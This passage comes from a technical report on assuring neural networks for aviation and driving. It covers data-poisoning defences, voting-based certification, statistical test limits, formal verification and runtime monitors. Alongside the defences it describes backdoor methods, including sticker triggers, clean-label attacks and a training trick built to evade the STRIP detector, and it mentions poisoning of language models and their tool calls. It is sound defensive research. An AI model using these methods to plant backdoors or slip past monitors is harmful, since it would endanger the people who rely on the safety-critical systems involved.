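A second labeller who has not seen the first label would write "stop" for each of those 50 pictures. Independent labelling therefore works well against the BadNets attack, but only on images that somebody relabels. If the 50 are in a dataset of 52,000 and a reviewer checks 300 at random, the chance that the sample includes any of them is only about 25%. Relabelling everything roughly doubles the cost of labelling.

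Even full relabelling cannot stop a clean-label attack, in which the attacker leaves the labels unchanged. The attacker might put the sticker on genuine speed-limit signs and smudge the numbers a little, so the sticker becomes the easiest clue for the model to learn. Every labeller would still label these as speed-limit signs. According to NIST, such attacks typically need more poisoned samples.

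### Filtering the data and inspecting the model

An early filter, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), rejects a sample if adding it to the training set lowers the model's accuracy. It is suited to catching crude poisoning that makes a model worse at everything. A picture of a stickered stop sign will usually pass, because adding one such picture has almost no effect on how the model handles clean images.

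Activation clustering instead uses the trained network's internal responses. The network may label a real sign "speed limit" because of the number on it, and a poisoned stop sign "speed limit" because of the sticker on it, so different neurons respond. Grouping the images in each class by these responses can separate the poisoned ones. NIST reports that filtering works better when the poison makes up a fairly large share of the data. Clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers evaded activation clustering and a similar method.

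Filters that remove unusual samples can also reduce a dataset's completeness. The construction worker whom SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected was an unusual sample, and so is a half-hidden stop sign in fog. A poisoning filter could remove such images after a team has paid to collect them. Someone should therefore review what the filter removes, which adds to the cost.

A deeper difficulty, which NIST takes from Khaddaj and colleagues, is that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. For example, a small plate below a real road sign can change the sign's meaning, and a good model should learn this. The training data alone do not show whether a small yellow mark is also a feature the model should learn or a backdoor planted by an attacker.

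Developers can also change the training method so that a few samples have less influence. A trimmed loss leaves out the examples that the model fits worst. This may discard difficult but genuine images. It also keeps poisoned examples once the model has learned the trigger, because the model then fits them well. Differential privacy adds carefully measured noise during training to limit how much any one example can affect the result. NIST lists it as a possible defence against targeted poisoning but warns that it may reduce accuracy.

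After training, developers can inspect the model for backdoors. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method, calculates the smallest change to the images that would make the model assign all of them to a given class, and repeats this for every class. If adding a small yellow square makes the model classify every image as a speed-limit sign, while every other class needs a much larger change, the model probably has a backdoor. The method needs more computation as the number of classes grows, and it becomes less effective as the trigger gets larger. Another approach is to train a separate classifier to recognise backdoored models, but developers must first train thousands of example models.

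If the inspection finds a backdoor, developers can prune the network or train it further on clean data. Some backdoors survive further training. Both repairs also change the model, so the developers have to repeat its verification. An inspection that finds no backdoor is weak evidence that none exists if an outside company trained the model, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide some backdoors from any practical inspection.

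### STRIP and attackers who know about it

EASA's 2024 concept paper cites *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) as an example of a check against poisoning. STRIP blends the incoming image with many others and runs the model on each mixture. If the image is a clean stop sign, the answers vary because the other pictures interfere with it. If the sign has a trigger, the answer stays the same, because a typical trigger works on any picture.

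The small sign classifier from the BadNets discussion shows why. Its score is *s* = −4*a* + 4*b* + 10*t*, where *a* stands for a red octagon, *b* for a white sign with a number and *t* for the sticker, and a positive score means "speed limit". Suppose blending two pictures averages their features:

| Incoming image | Blended with a clean stop sign | Blended with a clean speed-limit sign |
|---|---|---|
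| Clean stop sign | −4 (stop) | 0 (undecided) |
| Stop sign with sticker | 1 (speed limit) | 5 (speed limit) |

STRIP measures how much the answers vary by their average entropy:

*H* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *p*ₙᵢ log₂ *p*ₙᵢ

Here *N* is the number of blended images and *p*ₙᵢ is the probability the model gives to class *i* for blended image *n*. If the model always gives one class a probability of 1, *H* is 0. If it always divides its probability equally among four classes, *H* is 2. STRIP rejects inputs whose entropy falls below a threshold, which developers set using clean images.

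When its threshold was set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall. Gao and colleagues report that it rejected no clean images and missed no triggered ones in tests on German traffic signs. STRIP also caught a trigger that covered the whole image, which Neural Cleanse reportedly misses.

Using STRIP in a car would take a lot of computing power. With 100 blended images for each frame and 30 frames a second, the model would have to run about 3,000 times a second. If STRIP rejected 1% of clean frames, it would also raise a false alarm about every three seconds.

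EASA suggests applying STRIP before the model enters service, but Gao and colleagues designed it to check inputs while the model is in use. STRIP can flag a trigger only when one appears in an input, so it would find no triggers in a clean test set. An early check could still help if the test images came from the same poisoned source as the training data, because STRIP could then flag any stickered signs among them.

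An attacker can also build a backdoor that STRIP is poorly suited to detect, by using a trigger that works only on some classes of picture. Someone who wants cars to ignore stop signs, for example, only needs a sticker that works on stop signs. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger that succeeded 98.2% of the time on seven of ten classes, but only 19.7% and 12.4% of the time on two of the others. They concluded that STRIP is not effective against such triggers unless the defender already has some triggered images to study.

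Gao and colleagues then tested an attack designed to evade STRIP. They added 600 triggered pictures to the training data and blended each with ten others, giving the mixtures random labels. The model learned to give varied answers to blended images even when the trigger was present, so STRIP's threshold could no longer separate clean from triggered inputs. The attack still worked 99.95% of the time. However, even clean images now had abnormally high entropy, which developers could notice before release. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) described an attack that also removes this warning sign.

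Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, describe a "cat and mouse" game in which stronger poisoning attacks quickly break each new defence that lacks a proof. If a safety case cites a detector for poisoned data, an assessor should ask whether anyone has tested it against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked.

### A guarantee by majority vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that does not depend on recognising poisoned data. It divides the training data into separate slices, trains one model on each slice, and combines the models' predictions by vote. An extra poisoned image enters only one slice, so it can change only one vote.

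Suppose 250 models look at a stop sign. 160 vote "stop", 60 vote "speed limit" and 30 vote for other signs. Each poisoned image can at most move one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the lead by two. After 50 such images the vote is tied at 110 each, and the 51st changes the answer. In general, if the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the vote tolerates

(*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2

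added or removed images, rounded down. If the rule for ties favours the runner-up, developers subtract one vote from the lead first, which gives 49 here. An altered image counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one image and adding another, possibly in a different slice. The example therefore tolerates only about 25 altered images.

The proof requires each image's slice to be calculated only from that image's contents, so that adding one image cannot move the others. Training must also be exactly repeatable, which means fixing the order of the images and the random numbers. EASA already asks for evidence that training is reproducible, but here even small differences between runs would undermine the guarantee.

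The cost is that each model sees very little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on 39,209 German traffic signs in 43 classes. With 50 slices, each model has about 18 images per class, and with 100 slices it has nine:

| What the attacker may change | Number of models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for at least half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
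| Images and labels | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Images and labels | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Labels only | 50 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 |
| Labels only | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

More slices should allow a bigger lead, but with 100 slices the models became so inaccurate that the lead shrank. Results are much better when the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn general visual features from all the images and needs labels only from its own slice. The label-only version offers no protection if the attacker can also put stickers on the images, as in BadNets.

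The method also tolerates few changes compared with the number used in known attacks. In its best result on a dataset of handwritten digits, it tolerated 509 added or removed images for half the test set. Gao and colleagues planted a backdoor in a digit classifier by altering 600 images, which counts as 1,200 changes because each alteration is a removal and an addition. Developers would need at least 500 models that all agreed to tolerate the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used against language models.

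The guarantee covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states one condition, that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data. A sticker that hides most of the sign could fool them without any poisoning. The guarantee means that a limited amount of poison could not have changed the answer, not that the answer is right. If clean data would have produced a mistake, the vote can certify that mistake.

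A company cannot test the vote and then install one ordinary network trained on all the data, because the guarantee applies only to the vote. The car would have to run all 50 or 250 models. The winning answer's lead could then serve as a runtime monitor. If "stop" wins by only four votes, two poisoned images could have decided the result, and the car could treat the answer as uncertain.

Splitting the data by supplier or labelling batch might work better than splitting it by individual image. A bad batch could then affect only one model, however many images it contained, provided that the attacker could not change which batch an image belonged to. One model might be trained only on images of motorways and another only on images of city streets, so the models would differ more and the accuracy figures above might not hold.

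### Do newer versions cost less?

Several groups have found ways to get a stronger guarantee from the same data. Rezaei and colleagues add a second round of voting between the two leading answers. In the example above, the 30 models that voted for other signs would choose between "stop" and "speed limit". If 25 of them preferred "stop", the vote would be 185 to 65, and the number of poisoned images tolerated could rise from 50 to as many as 60. On German traffic signs, this raised the share of test images with a correct and guaranteed answer by up to 3.5%.

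Levine and Feizi's proof assumes that one poisoned sample is enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote eight to two, and ties go to the leader. Levine and Feizi's proof then guarantees the result against three changed labels. If changing any one vote takes 20 labels, an attacker needs 80 to change four votes, so the ensemble tolerates 79.

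With this method, ten models tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels on a standard image dataset than 1,000 models did under the older proof, which would make voting far more practical. However, the method covers only changed labels, and its exact calculation applies to an idealised network of infinite width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a looser calculation for networks of ordinary size.

Voting can also protect language models. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, distinguish between guaranteeing that no word of an answer changes and guaranteeing that a particular harmful answer cannot appear. The second guarantee is often enough. When an assistant is about to transfer money, for example, a change to the account number matters more than a change to the first word of its answer. They certified an agent's tool calls,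 the commands it sends to other software, against an attacker who changes up to 0.5% of the dataset. In practical backdoor tests, voting cut the attack's success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

Running many language models for each answer is slow, and Ghitu and Wicker call the delay an open challenge. Training only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee. If all the models start from the same pretrained network, the guarantee does not cover poison in that network's original training data.

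Some data are hard to slice. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, a 2026 study of networks that learn from linked records, found that dividing the labels into 100 slices cut accuracy to just over 20% on one dataset. The study's own method reached about 70–80% accuracy on other datasets. But when an attacker could change both labels and links, the method could guarantee hardly any answers against even a single change.

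There may be a limit to how much such guarantees can improve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the amount of poison a dataset can tolerate depends on how many clean examples a model needs to learn the task. If a model needs 1,000 images and the dataset has 50,000, the limit would be 50 poisoned images, to within a constant factor. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general, but if it holds, voting is already close to the best possible defence, and the main way to improve it is to find models that learn from fewer examples.

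### What the standards require

An assessor judging whether a company has done enough to defend against data poisoning can consult several documents, but none prescribes a defence and a pass mark for a particular safety function.

EASA sets applicants three objectives: to identify the security risks that affect safety, including poisoning (IS-01), to document a plan to reduce them (IS-02), and to provide evidence that the protection works (IS-03). EASA admits that no commonly recognised measure has proved effective in all cases, which makes IS-03 the hardest to meet. A reasonable approach would be for an independent team to plant backdoors in a copy of the dataset and count how many the developers find. The result would apply only to the kinds of attack the team tried.

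EASA also expects the protection to weaken faster than in ordinary aviation systems as new attacks appear. Its organisational provisions therefore ask companies to keep assessing the risk of altered training, validation and test data (ORG-02), to analyse events in service (ORG-03), and to give suppliers and users a way to report weaknesses (ORG-05). Part of this is already law, since two EU regulations, which took effect in October 2025 and in 2026, require approved aviation organisations to manage security risks that could affect safety. EASA gives data poisoning during development as an example of such a risk.

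Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning. A labeller who misuses authorised access may not count as an unauthorised third party, so meeting Article 15 may not protect a company against poisoning by its own suppliers.

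The draft European standard prEN 18282 (May 2026) is meant to put those five verbs into practice. Its material on data poisoning has a heading for each verb, and a separate clause covers testing resistance to poisoning. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative if it justifies the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible while methods are immature, but it leaves the assessor to judge whether the alternative is good enough.

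*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets out 13 principles covering AI systems from design to disposal. It comes from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and related technologies.

| Document | Status | Most relevant content on poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, 2024 | Identify the risk, reduce it, and verify that the protection works |
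| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, on the same postponed timetable as Article 10 | Prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, where appropriate |
| prEN 18282 | Draft, with publication planned for January 2027 | Measures under each of those five headings, and poisoning tests |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard, adopted in December 2025 | Protect assets, secure the supply chain, document data, test, and monitor |
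| NIST AI 100-2 | Reference report, March 2025 | Known attacks and defences, with their weaknesses |

These documents work best together. ETSI's principles give a company a baseline, and EASA's objectives connect security to the safety assessment. An assessor can use NIST AI 100-2, which sets no requirements, to find out how a proposed defence has failed before.

### One dataset, two sets of standards

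The first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 leaves information security to other documents. SAE International and EUROCAE approved a subgroup on the subject in July 2025, and a month later the subgroup was still working on its charter. The split is reasonable because aviation already has separate rules and specialists for security, and adding a fast-moving subject could have further delayed a standard that was already late.

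An attacker can break assumptions that the safety process depends on. Suppose an aircraft has two runway-detection networks and each misses one image in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same image only one time in a million. EASA asks applicants to check that such errors are uncorrelated, and tests on clean images might confirm it. But if the developers trained both networks on the same poisoned dataset, a single trigger could still make both fail together, and the safety team would have claimed credit for a backup that does not work under attack.

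EASA's guidance allows a company to use safety monitors and backup systems to compensate for some gaps in learning assurance or explainability, but not for missing evidence that a system meets the security objectives. EASA also wants AI systems to fail safely under an unforeseen attack, so a company may need a backup system as well as the security evidence.

The two teams can also undo each other's work. A security team might delete a suspicious batch that contained most of the night-time images, or a safety team might fill a gap in the dataset with images from an unvetted supplier. Until aviation has a joint method, companies could write some security rules into their data requirements. For instance, they could require training and test images to come from different suppliers, so that one poisoned source cannot both insert a backdoor and make it look like an improvement in testing.

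## What can testing, proof and runtime monitoring show about a trained model?

Even with clean, documented and protected data, developers still have to show how the trained model will behave in operation. The simplest approach is to measure the model's errors during development and work out how much worse it could do in operation.

### The generalisation gap

EASA defines the generalisation gap as the difference between two error rates:

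*G* = |*E*ₒᵤₜ − *E*ᵢₙ|

*E*ᵢₙ is the model's error on the training data, and *E*ₒᵤₜ is its expected error in operation. Objective LM-04 is to provide a limit on *G*, the gap between the two. Any such limit holds only with a stated probability, because the training data are a sample that may by chance be unrepresentative.

EASA's example of a limit goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971. It depends on the VC dimension, *d*, which measures how flexible a type of model is. Roughly, *d* is the largest number of examples that models of this type can fit perfectly however someone labels them. If a model could have fitted random labels just as well, its success on the real ones is little evidence that it will work on new images. With *N* training examples, and with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*,

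*G* < √((*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*)

Suppose a network has a VC dimension of one million, its developers train it on ten million images, and they want 95% confidence (*δ* = 0.05). Then ln(2*N*/*d*) is ln 20, or about 3, so the top of the fraction is about three million. Dividing by ten million gives 0.30, and the square root is 0.55. A network that gets 2% of its training images wrong could therefore get up to 57% wrong in operation, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. To reduce the 0.55 to 0.01, or one percentage point, the developers would need about 124 billion images.

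The bound is loose because it has to hold for every model of that type and every possible source of data. Real networks usually generalise far better, so a figure of 0.55 doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular network is good or bad. EASA lets applicants use tighter bounds if researchers find them.

### What a held-out test can show

EASA's alternative is to calculate the limit from a separate test set, which removes the model's complexity from the formula. With *n* test images, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the measured error is within

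√(ln 40 / 2*n*)

of the true one. The developers in the stop-sign example set aside 20% of 52,000 images, which is 10,400, and for that number the margin is 1.3 percentage points. If the network gets 4% of them wrong, its true error is probably between 2.7% and 5.3%. The margin is the same for a network with a thousand weights or a billion.

The calculation assumes that the images are independent draws from the conditions of operation. If they are instead 30 frames of each of 347 signs, and the network gets either all or none of a sign's frames right, the test has only 347 independent results and the margin grows to 7.3 points. The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test set to choose the model. Picking the best of 100 finished candidates by their test scores widens the margin to 2.0 points. No formula corrects for a difference between test and operating conditions, such as testing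 on German roads and driving on British ones.

### How many failure-free hours?

A margin of 1.3 points is no use for failures that should almost never happen. For these, testers can use a calculation known as the rule of three. If the true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

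(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The same reasoning applies to hours of operation, so showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 300,000 hours without a failure. If one failure occurs, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the test has to run more than 50% longer.

| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One vehicle running non-stop | 100 vehicles, each running 3,000 hours a year |
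|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 10,000 years |

The top row shows the limit Li Bo gave for automated driving, which a car maker could test. The other two rows show the usual aviation limits for major and catastrophic failures of large aeroplanes. Assurance level C corresponds to major failures. The draft aviation standard covers systems only up to level C, so it stops at about the point where testing by flying becomes impractical.

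Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A single copy of a system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and the first failure among 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years. They also examined two shortcuts. The first was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Using data from six real programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that must be fixed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The second was to test faster than real time, but this helps only if the system receives inputs rarely, and a flight control system receives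 ten or more a second.

The second shortcut fails because somebody still has to collect billions of hours of independent images, even though a trained network can process stored images much faster than a camera records them. Simulation can supply those hours, but the result then depends on whether the simulator produces the situations that cause real failures.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest level, although another part of the standard recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

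Conventional airborne software has not passed a three-billion-hour test either. Its developers use traceable requirements, reviews and structural coverage to support claims that testing cannot establish. Testing a learned component has the same statistical limit, but less of this other evidence is available, so researchers have looked for replacements.

### Do neuron-coverage measures find faults?

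In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues adapted the idea of structural coverage to neural networks. They proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. The reasoning is that neurons that no test activates may contain behaviour that nobody has examined. In 2018 Youcheng Sun and colleagues proposed measures modelled on MC/DC. These measures check whether a change in one neuron affects a neuron in the next layer.

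A network can reach 100% neuron coverage, the basic measure, and still have a fault. In the small oil-light network, a single test with both sensors reading low activates both neurons, but the network's fault remains.

Experiments on larger networks have given similar results. In 2019 Zenan Li and colleagues reported that, in test sets of natural images, structural coverage did not correlate strongly with the number of misclassified images. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test images to increase neuron coverage. These images revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and skewed the network's predictions towards certain classes.

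Low neuron coverage may be a useful warning, since a test set that leaves half the neurons inactive is probably too uniform. But high coverage doesn't show that the tests were good, and an assessor should not accept it as a substitute for the MC/DC figure in DO-178C.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification can establish that a network's output is right for every input in a range, which no number of tests can do. The verifier takes the network and a property, such as "the light comes on whenever sensor 1 reads between 5 and 10 psi below the limit and sensor 2 reads between 0 and 10 psi above it". It either proves the property, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

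In the oil-light network, the first neuron computes 0.6*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂, where *x*₁ runs from 5 to 10 and *x*₂ from −10 to 0. The smallest possible sum is 3 − 4 = −1. Since that is negative, the neuron might output 0, and the verifier cannot yet prove that the light comes on, so it splits the range of *x*₂ in half. Between −5 and 0, the smallest sum is 3 − 2 = 1, which proves that the light comes on for every combination of readings in that half. Between −10 and −5, the smallest sum is still −1, so the verifier splits again or tries individual points. At *x*₁ = 5 and *x*₂ = −10, both neurons output 0 and the light stays off, which is the error that two tests satisfying MC/DC missed.

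The leading tools calculate bounds and split the problem where the bounds are too loose, a method called branch and bound. This is difficult because there can be so many splits. Each neuron of this kind can be either active or at zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns of activity. The tools therefore need bounds tight enough to rule out most of these patterns at once.

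### From ACAS Xu to image networks

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed its large lookup table into 45 small networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

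The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools can now settle all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so about a quarter of the checks exposed a fault.

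These properties cover wide ranges of flight conditions, which is what a safety engineer wants. EASA's remark that formal methods are limited to local evaluations is therefore too pessimistic for networks with a few numerical inputs. But each proof covers only one piece of advice at one moment. It does not show that two aircraft will stay apart over the next minute, because that also depends on how they move. Sasaki and colleagues make the same distinction in *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* between the competition's questions, which concern a network alone, and their own, which concern a network controlling a moving system.

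In the 2026 competition the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table gives its results on six of the 24 sets of problems:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice across ranges of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | Stable, in the expected range, and changing in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
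| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German traffic signs | About 0.9–1.8 million | Same answer if each pixel value changes by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | Same answer if the camera moves or turns very slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after small changes to between one pixel value and all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

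A network's number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every problem for VGG-16, which is more than a thousand times the size of the transformers, but failed to settle more than a third of the transformer problems. The overall success rate of 94% also does not predict how well the tool would do on a new network, because researchers chose the problems, sometimes after removing those that were too easy.

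The component-life networks, which Collins Aerospace contributed, are the most encouraging case for aviation. Their inputs are sensor readings, so engineers could write meaningful properties, for example that the predicted life should move in the right direction when a reading changes. The least encouraging results came from the traffic-sign networks, for which no tool proved any of the 45 properties. These networks are unusual, though, because their weights can only be plus or minus one.

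### Why small changes to an image are not pedestrians

Nobody can write "every image that contains a pedestrian" as a set of limits on pixel values. Each of the competition's image problems therefore starts from a particular picture, and the task is to determine whether the model's answer stays the same when every pixel value changes a little. A proof that it does is useful against sensor noise and some adversarial inputs, but it covers only that picture and its near copies.

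A robustness proof may cover only small changes to each pixel. Suppose the limit is 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. If the camera shifts sideways by one pixel, some pixels that showed dark road at a value of 60 now show a white line at 200. That change of 140 is more than 17 times the limit, so the proof does not cover a shift that no driver would notice. A pedestrian who turns around or puts on a coat changes far more pixels than this shift does. SMIRK's developers could have proved their pedestrian network robust to small pixel changes in all its training images without learning anything about how the system would treat a construction worker.

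The indoor-object problems allow for camera movement, but only of about a hundredth of a millimetre, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A car at 30 mph moves about 45 centimetres between frames at 30 frames a second, about 45,000 times as far. Even within those small limits, the tools found six counterexamples.

Developers can make networks easier to verify by training them for it, at a price in accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves that no allowed change alters the answer:

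| Allowed change to each pixel value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

A car maker would be unlikely to accept a network that gets 43% of clean pictures wrong in exchange for proofs about a third of the pictures. Checking also takes a lot of computing time. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

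Some researchers avoid pixel limits by putting an image generator in front of the network. In one set of problems that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the combined network takes an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centre line, its heading, and two numbers that vary the appearance of the scene. It generates the camera image and then the steering command. The verifier can work with these four meaningful numbers, and in 2026 nine tools settled all 60 problems. Such a proof is about taxiing aircraft rather than pixels, but it covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces worn markings or a wet surface, the proof doesn't cover them. The developers therefore have to show that the generator is representative, as they had to for the dataset.

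### Can a proof be wrong?

Verification tools, like other software, have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. One tool gave 955, largely because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and even the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers produced it in two months, mainly by directing an AI coding agent.

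Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof comes to light only if another tool finds a genuine counterexample. On the vision transformer problems, a tool called ACT returned proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN returned 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition, and the transformer set was unlikely to expose a false proof because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. Some of the competition's problems now have answers known in advance, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. An assessor would be wise to ask for such proofs, or at least for agreement between two unrelated tools.

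Many verifiers treat a model's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to a boundary can change from valid to invalid depending on the details of how the software runs. Developers therefore need to repeat a proof on the converted model or show that the rounding is too small to matter.

### Monitors and simple fallbacks

If nobody can show that a network is right often enough, engineers can try to make its errors harmless. A runtime monitor watches the system and hands control to something simpler if the system crosses a limit. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, describes this design for aircraft. Its first edition in 2017 covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more widely. The design has a complex function (which may be a neural network), a safety monitor, a switch,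 one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that supplies the other parts with data.

Suppose a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. A monitor compares the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the taxiway, and if the aircraft strays too far from the centre line, the switch disconnects the network and applies the brakes. Because the monitor uses only a few numbers, engineers can write its requirements, trace them to code and measure MC/DC in the usual way. They must prove that the monitor, switch and brakes work whatever the network does, but they no longer have to prove that the network steers correctly. In 2020 Cofer and colleagues demonstrated a similar system, based on F3269, that kept a taxiing aircraft safe despite defects in its network.

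The monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to succeed. At 10 metres per second, an aircraft that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is pointing 5 degrees away from the centre line, it drifts another 2.2 metres sideways in that distance. A half-second delay before braking raises the drift to 2.6 metres, so the limit that triggers braking must lie at least that far inside the edge of the pavement. A much tighter limit will make the aircraft keep stopping unnecessarily.

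Some F-16 fighters have used a similar arrangement since 2014. A system calculates when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved more than ten pilots. The unpredictable component in this case is a human pilot rather than a trained model, but the monitor works regardless of why the aircraft is diving.

That independence from the cause reduces the burden of proof. Suppose the target is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the network alone fails once per 1,000 hours. The monitor then has to catch 99 failures in 100. By the rule of three, showing this from experience would take 300 network failures, all of them caught. Collecting them would take 300,000 hours, exactly as long as testing the whole system directly. Testers could create failures artificially, but they would have to argue that these resemble the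 real ones. The monitor therefore saves effort only if engineers can show that it works by analysing the monitor itself.

Proof and monitoring can also support each other. In 2021 Mathieu Damour and colleagues designed a version of ACAS Xu that keeps part of the original lookup table on board. The system uses the network where formal verification supports its advice, and the table everywhere else. The monitor only has to compare a few numbers to check which region the current flight conditions fall in.

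### Where monitors fail

A runtime monitor is of little use unless the system has a safe state to switch to. Braking is safe for a taxiing aircraft but not for one that has just touched down at 70 metres per second. If that aircraft points 5 degrees off the centre line of a runway 45 metres wide, it reaches the edge in less than four seconds. It can't stop in that time, and a surprised pilot can barely take over. The runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied operates in this phase, which helps to explain why its assurance level is A. Cars on motorways have a similar problem, because stopping in a fast lane can cause a crash.

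Other monitors fail because they would have to repeat the network's task. To detect that a network has missed a temporary stop sign, which no map shows, a monitor needs its own camera and probably its own neural network, which the developers then have to verify too. In the oil-light example, the perfect monitor is the original two lines of code, which could replace the network entirely. Monitors are most valuable when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

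Two networks that monitor each other may also fail together. Butler and Finelli showed that engineers cannot establish by experiment that separately written programs fail independently at the very low rates aviation requires. Independence is even less plausible for networks trained on similar data, because the same fog can make both fail. Using different sensors, such as a camera and a radar, makes independence more plausible but does not prove it.

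### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that cannot check a model's output can still test whether the current input resembles the data used in development. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the public version of EASA and Daedalean's second report, calls this an essential prerequisite for any guarantee of performance on unseen data. The check is needed because a test result applies only to conditions like those of the test.

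A monitor can easily check whether a few numerical inputs resemble the training data. The two pressures in the oil-light network's training data always rose and fell together, so a monitor could catch the fatal case by flagging any reading in which they differ by more than they ever did in training. For images, a monitor can check brightness or blur against the ODD, but it has no simple way to detect an unfamiliar object.

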